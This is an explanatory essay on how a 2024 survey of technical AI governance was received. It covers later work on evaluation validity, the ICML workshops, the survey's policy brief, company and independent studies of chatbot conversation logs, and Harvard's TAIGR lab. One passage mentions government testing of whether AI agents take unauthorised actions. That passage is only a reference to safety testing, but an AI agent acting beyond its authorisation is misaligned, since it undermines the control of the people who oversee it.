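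BetterBench is also weaker evidence of the lab's influence than it seems, because Koyejo is not an author and the last author, usually the senior researcher, is Mykel Kochenderfer, Reuel's adviser outside STAIR. Reuel's papers on validity with Koyejo date from 2025, after the survey's preprint, so some of the influence may have run from the survey to the lab. On this evidence, STAIR's members probably helped shape the part on evaluation, but nothing indicates that they were its main authors.

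### From test scores to claims about AI

The later work starts from a question that BetterBench left open, which is what a good score allows people to conclude. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of results on narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions, to support broad claims, such as that a model can reason in general. It proposes a framework for starting with the claim and then working out what evidence would support it. Koyejo was one of the paper's two senior authors and had written several earlier papers with its first author, Olawale Salaudeen of MIT.

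In September 2025, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues published a shorter version for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*. It reduces the framework to three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? Their example is GPQA, the benchmark that did well in BetterBench. They regard GPQA as rigorous but criticize how people interpret and market its results.

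Suppose a company cites a high score on GPQA as evidence that its model reasons like a scientist. GPQA consists of difficult exam questions with known answers, so the score supports the narrower claim that the model can answer such questions. To support the broader claim about reasoning across scientific work, the company would need evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems, can detect when an experiment has gone wrong, and does not rely on having seen the questions before.

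The three questions are useful because an official can ask them without being able to run a test. They help more with spotting a weak claim than with supplying the missing evidence. If a law covered models that can "substantially help" someone make a biological weapon, an official could learn from the questions that a biology quiz is poor evidence that a model can or can't do this. A regulator would still need a better test, perhaps one that compares how far people get with and without the model.

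STAIR is one of many groups working on evaluation. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Koyejo co-wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, argues that fixed benchmarks have problems with validity, while evaluations designed case by case rarely scale. Cost is another difficulty, and Stanford University's list of the lab's publications includes a 2025 paper on making evaluation both reliable and efficient. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that models had mastered some benchmarks within months of their release, and by late 2026 the leading models had largely solved many of those that were hard in 2025. Even a valid benchmark can no longer rank the leading models once they all score close to the maximum.

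## How was the survey received, and what followed from it?

### Peer review

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) reviews papers in public on OpenReview. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether the paper would interest some of the journal's readers. They don't have to rate its importance, so acceptance doesn't mean they thought the survey's 101 questions were the right ones.

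TMLR (2025) announced in its digest of 20 April 2025 that the survey had also received a Survey Certification, a label for unusually thorough or insightful surveys. One other paper, on neural networks for physics problems, got the same certification that week.

The journal version added an appendix on method. Without it, readers of the preprint could hardly tell how much the six capacities drew on existing literature and how much on the authors' judgement.

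### Papers and workshops that use the survey

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) uses the taxonomy extensively. It argues that diplomats and military staff began using AI before anyone had built suitable ways to evaluate it in their work. It examines each of the six capacities and finds that the gap affects them all. If an embassy uses a model to summarise diplomatic cables, for example, outsiders can't see the cables, and an omission may not matter until months later, so both access and assessment are harder than for a customer-service chatbot. The paper focuses less on whether a model is "good" at foreign policy than on what happens when officials and models work together.

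Other papers only mention the survey. *Beyond Training* (2026), which is about governing AI models while they are running rather than during training, credits the survey with presenting technical AI governance as a research programme, then develops its own taxonomy. It also mentions a related taxonomy by Arslan that covers only evaluation, access and verification.

Stephen Casper, the survey's third author, led a later survey in the same journal, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, 2026). It lists 16 problems with open-weight models, a much narrower subject than that of the 2024 survey, which lists 101 problems.

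The term is also now the name of a workshop series at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI research conferences. Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) held the first, the *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*, in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. Four of its eight organisers had written the survey: Bucknall, Soder, Reuel and Robert Trager. The page for the evening social, *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), lists 225 attendees. That is a good turnout for a subject whose name the survey's authors couldn't find in the literature when they began. But they helped run the workshop, so it is better evidence of their own efforts than of independent adoption.

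The second workshop took place in Seoul in July 2026. In their proposal, *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei repeat the survey's definition almost word for word and complain that the field still lacks a consistent venue. Contributors came from well beyond the group that wrote the survey. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, had six papers there, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). One argues that states may lose the option to govern AI if they wait too long. Another examines how far distributed training, which spreads a training run over many locations, would undermine governance that relies on controlling chips.

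The second of these topics would fit in the survey's column on compute, but MIRI's researchers could have arrived at it without the survey, because compute governance was already an established subject in 2024. The survey's influence is easier to see in the workshops, which gave such work a common name and a place to be presented, than in anyone's choice of research question.

### The policy brief

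The survey includes a policy brief with four recommendations. Governments should fund research in technical AI governance and work closely with technical experts. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, should do this research in-house. AI summits and international reports on AI should also address the subject.

Some of what the brief recommends was already under way. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the institute was testing models before the survey appeared. It has continued its own research, and Oliver Makins of the institute spoke about testing whether AI agents take unauthorised actions at a governance workshop held by EurIPS (2025), a European machine-learning conference. International reports had also started. Yoshua Bengio, one of the survey's authors, chairs the International AI Safety Report,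 whose interim edition came out two months before the preprint.

Contact between officials and technical experts is easier to document after the survey than before it. In April 2025, more than 150 researchers, other technical experts and policymakers met in Washington to discuss topics such as chip tracking and secure facilities for evaluating models, according to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025). The think tank interface announced that the Vancouver workshop would bring AI researchers together with representatives of governance institutions. Carlos Mougan, one of that workshop's organisers, spoke at the EurIPS event five months later as a member of the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. There is therefore some overlap between the people who build the field and those who apply the rules. There is little reason to credit the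 survey with this, since the AI Act gave the office its own reasons to hire technical staff.

Training places are one sign of interest in funding technical governance. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, offered technical governance as one of its tracks in winter 2025. Across all tracks, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 places. But the brief asked for public money, and MATS isn't a government programme.

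### Records of how people use AI

Conversation logs can show what people ask a model to do, while tests before release only show what it can do. The logs might reveal, for example, that many people use a general chatbot for medical advice, which would give a regulator a reason to test it on medical questions. Reuel and Bucknall therefore listed access to such logs as an open problem, and noted that no provider had made the data widely available. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the logs private, but also a good reason to be careful with them, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, colleagues and marriages.

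Companies have since published large studies of their own logs. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT covered more than a million conversations. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, software removed personal details from the messages to protect privacy, and language models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose. The researchers saw only the resulting categories, never the text.

To study users' jobs and demographics, OpenAI used a "data clean room", in which an outside company holds the data and researchers can run only pre-approved queries. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that the clean room released results only for groups of at least 100 users. A researcher could find out how often people in a large occupation used ChatGPT for work, but not what any individual had asked.

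Microsoft researchers analysed 37.5 million anonymised Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. According to IBM, they found weekly and seasonal patterns, including a sharp rise in conversations about relationships on Valentine's Day.

These studies are far larger than anything outsiders could do, but outsiders can't check them. A company decides which questions to ask of its data, which conversations to leave out and which results to publish. Reuel told Guo in an August 2026 MIT Technology Review article, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

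The AI Observatory is meant to provide such a source. Reuel leads it with Shayne Longpre, a recent PhD graduate of the MIT Media Lab. The Observatory's researchers combined seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. Guo reports that the result contains 85,633 turns (a user's prompt and the model's response) in 24,521 conversations. They come from 5,000 people who used 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, between 2023 and 2025.

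The Observatory's best-known result concerns Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic's method would have filtered out 48% of the conversations in the researchers' own data, according to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*. The Belfer Center presents this as a sign that company reports lean towards uses at work.

A filter of that size can greatly change the overall picture. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 conversations are about work. If a filter removes 480 conversations, none of them about work, 520 remain and the share about work rises from 40% to 77%, although every remaining conversation is real and correctly labelled. This is the extreme case, and a filter that also removed some work conversations would distort the share less.

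However, the 48% figure describes the Observatory's data. Anthropic's users may have more conversations about work, in which case the same method would remove fewer conversations. Not all company reports make AI look like mainly a tool for work, either. OpenAI's study found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% over the period it covered. OpenAI and Anthropic have different customers and count different things, so a policymaker who read only one company's report could easily be misled about AI use as a whole.

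The Observatory has its own weaknesses. It has about one conversation for every 1,500 in Microsoft's study, and people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that people may also behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Someone might avoid asking about an embarrassing symptom, for example. The same paper considers existing conversation datasets better than the companies' aggregate reports, but says researchers need to follow the same people over time. Otherwise, they can't see whether someone who began by asking for recipes later came to rely on the chatbot for decisions about money or family.

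Logs also help narrow the gap between benchmarks and real use. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real conversations from several chatbots, points out that most common benchmarks consist of single questions, while real users ask follow-up questions and change their minds. Even the best models of 2025 became less reliable when users refined their instructions over several turns, which a test without such conversations would miss.

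In 2026, outsiders know much more about how people use AI than they did when the survey came out, but mostly from summaries that companies chose to publish and conversations that volunteers donated. If a company let independent researchers choose the queries in a similar clean room, with the same limit of 100 users, they could check its findings without reading anyone's messages. The company's willingness would be a bigger obstacle than the technology.

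### The lab at Harvard

The Belfer Center lists the AI Observatory among the work of its Technical AI Governance Research (TAIGR) Lab, which Reuel and Casper lead together. The center is part of the Harvard Kennedy School, where Casper is now an assistant professor.

In the survey, Reuel and Bucknall mostly asked for tools that did not exist. The lab also wants to find out which governance measures work once adopted, and to use evidence from real use and incidents to improve evaluations. For example, if criminals got past a safeguard that had passed its tests, researchers could use the case to design a harder test.

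Its main report so far is a "pre-mortem" on the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The report draws on three years of criminal misuse of advanced AI and offers nine predictions and two scenarios.

### Objections and replies

Reuel and Bucknall themselves raise several of the main objections to the survey. They warn against expecting technical tools to solve political problems, and describe their field as one part of AI governance. These caveats are fair, but a list of 101 research questions still makes it tempting to treat every difficulty as a matter for research. With user logs, for example, better privacy technology would remove one of the companies' reasons for refusing access, but a company that preferred secrecy could still refuse until a law required it to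 cooperate.

They also acknowledge that governance tools can serve other ends, including surveillance. A cloud company that can recognise a large training run has learned something about what its customers do, and a government could demand the same information about a newspaper or an opposition party. Part of the answer is to build tools that reveal as little as possible, and many of the survey's questions are about how to do this. Timed signals, for instance, show roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. But design protects less against a government that can order a more intrusive version, so legal limits on who may use the tools also matter.

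The taxonomy can be criticized for resting on the opinions of the experts who made it, with no correct answer to compare it with. The authors admit that it has limits. Its usefulness is easier to judge than its correctness, but the evidence for it is mixed. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* applied all six capacities to a subject the survey wasn't written for. However, Casper's later survey groups its problems under training data, training algorithms, evaluations, deployment and ecosystem monitoring, which mixes the original survey's capacities with its targets, even though Casper helped write the original. The taxonomy seems to work well as a checklist, but researchers don't need to keep its capacities and targets separate.

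*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* also calls foreign policy a blind spot of technical AI governance and notes that the survey's taxonomy is deliberately general. It argues that the capacities are most needed where the usual conditions for evaluation are weakest. A general taxonomy can't identify those places. This criticism applies more to the field than to the survey, which did not set out to cover particular uses of AI. The paper also uses the survey's six capacities, which suggests that others can fill such gaps without replacing the taxonomy.

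A funder who can afford ten projects may have the opposite complaint, that the survey covers too much and gives no starting point. Reuel and Bucknall present their questions as examples and their catalog as incomplete. There is a case for leaving the questions unranked, since the most urgent problem depends on which laws are in force, and American policy changed between the preprint and the journal version. But they could have marked which questions a small team could answer in a year and which would need new chips. Those labels would have gone out of date much more slowly than a ranking.

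Technical AI governance also overlaps with AI safety research. The survey lists making open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning, which safety researchers would also consider part of their field. Soder and Wei's proposal for the second workshop widens the overlap by including "safeguards" among its examples of technical AI governance. The survey's definition allows for this because it classifies work by purpose, so work that supports governance counts whatever else it does. The overlap is harmless for researchers, but it makes it harder to tell whether governments have followed the brief's advice on funding, because the same grant could count towards either field.
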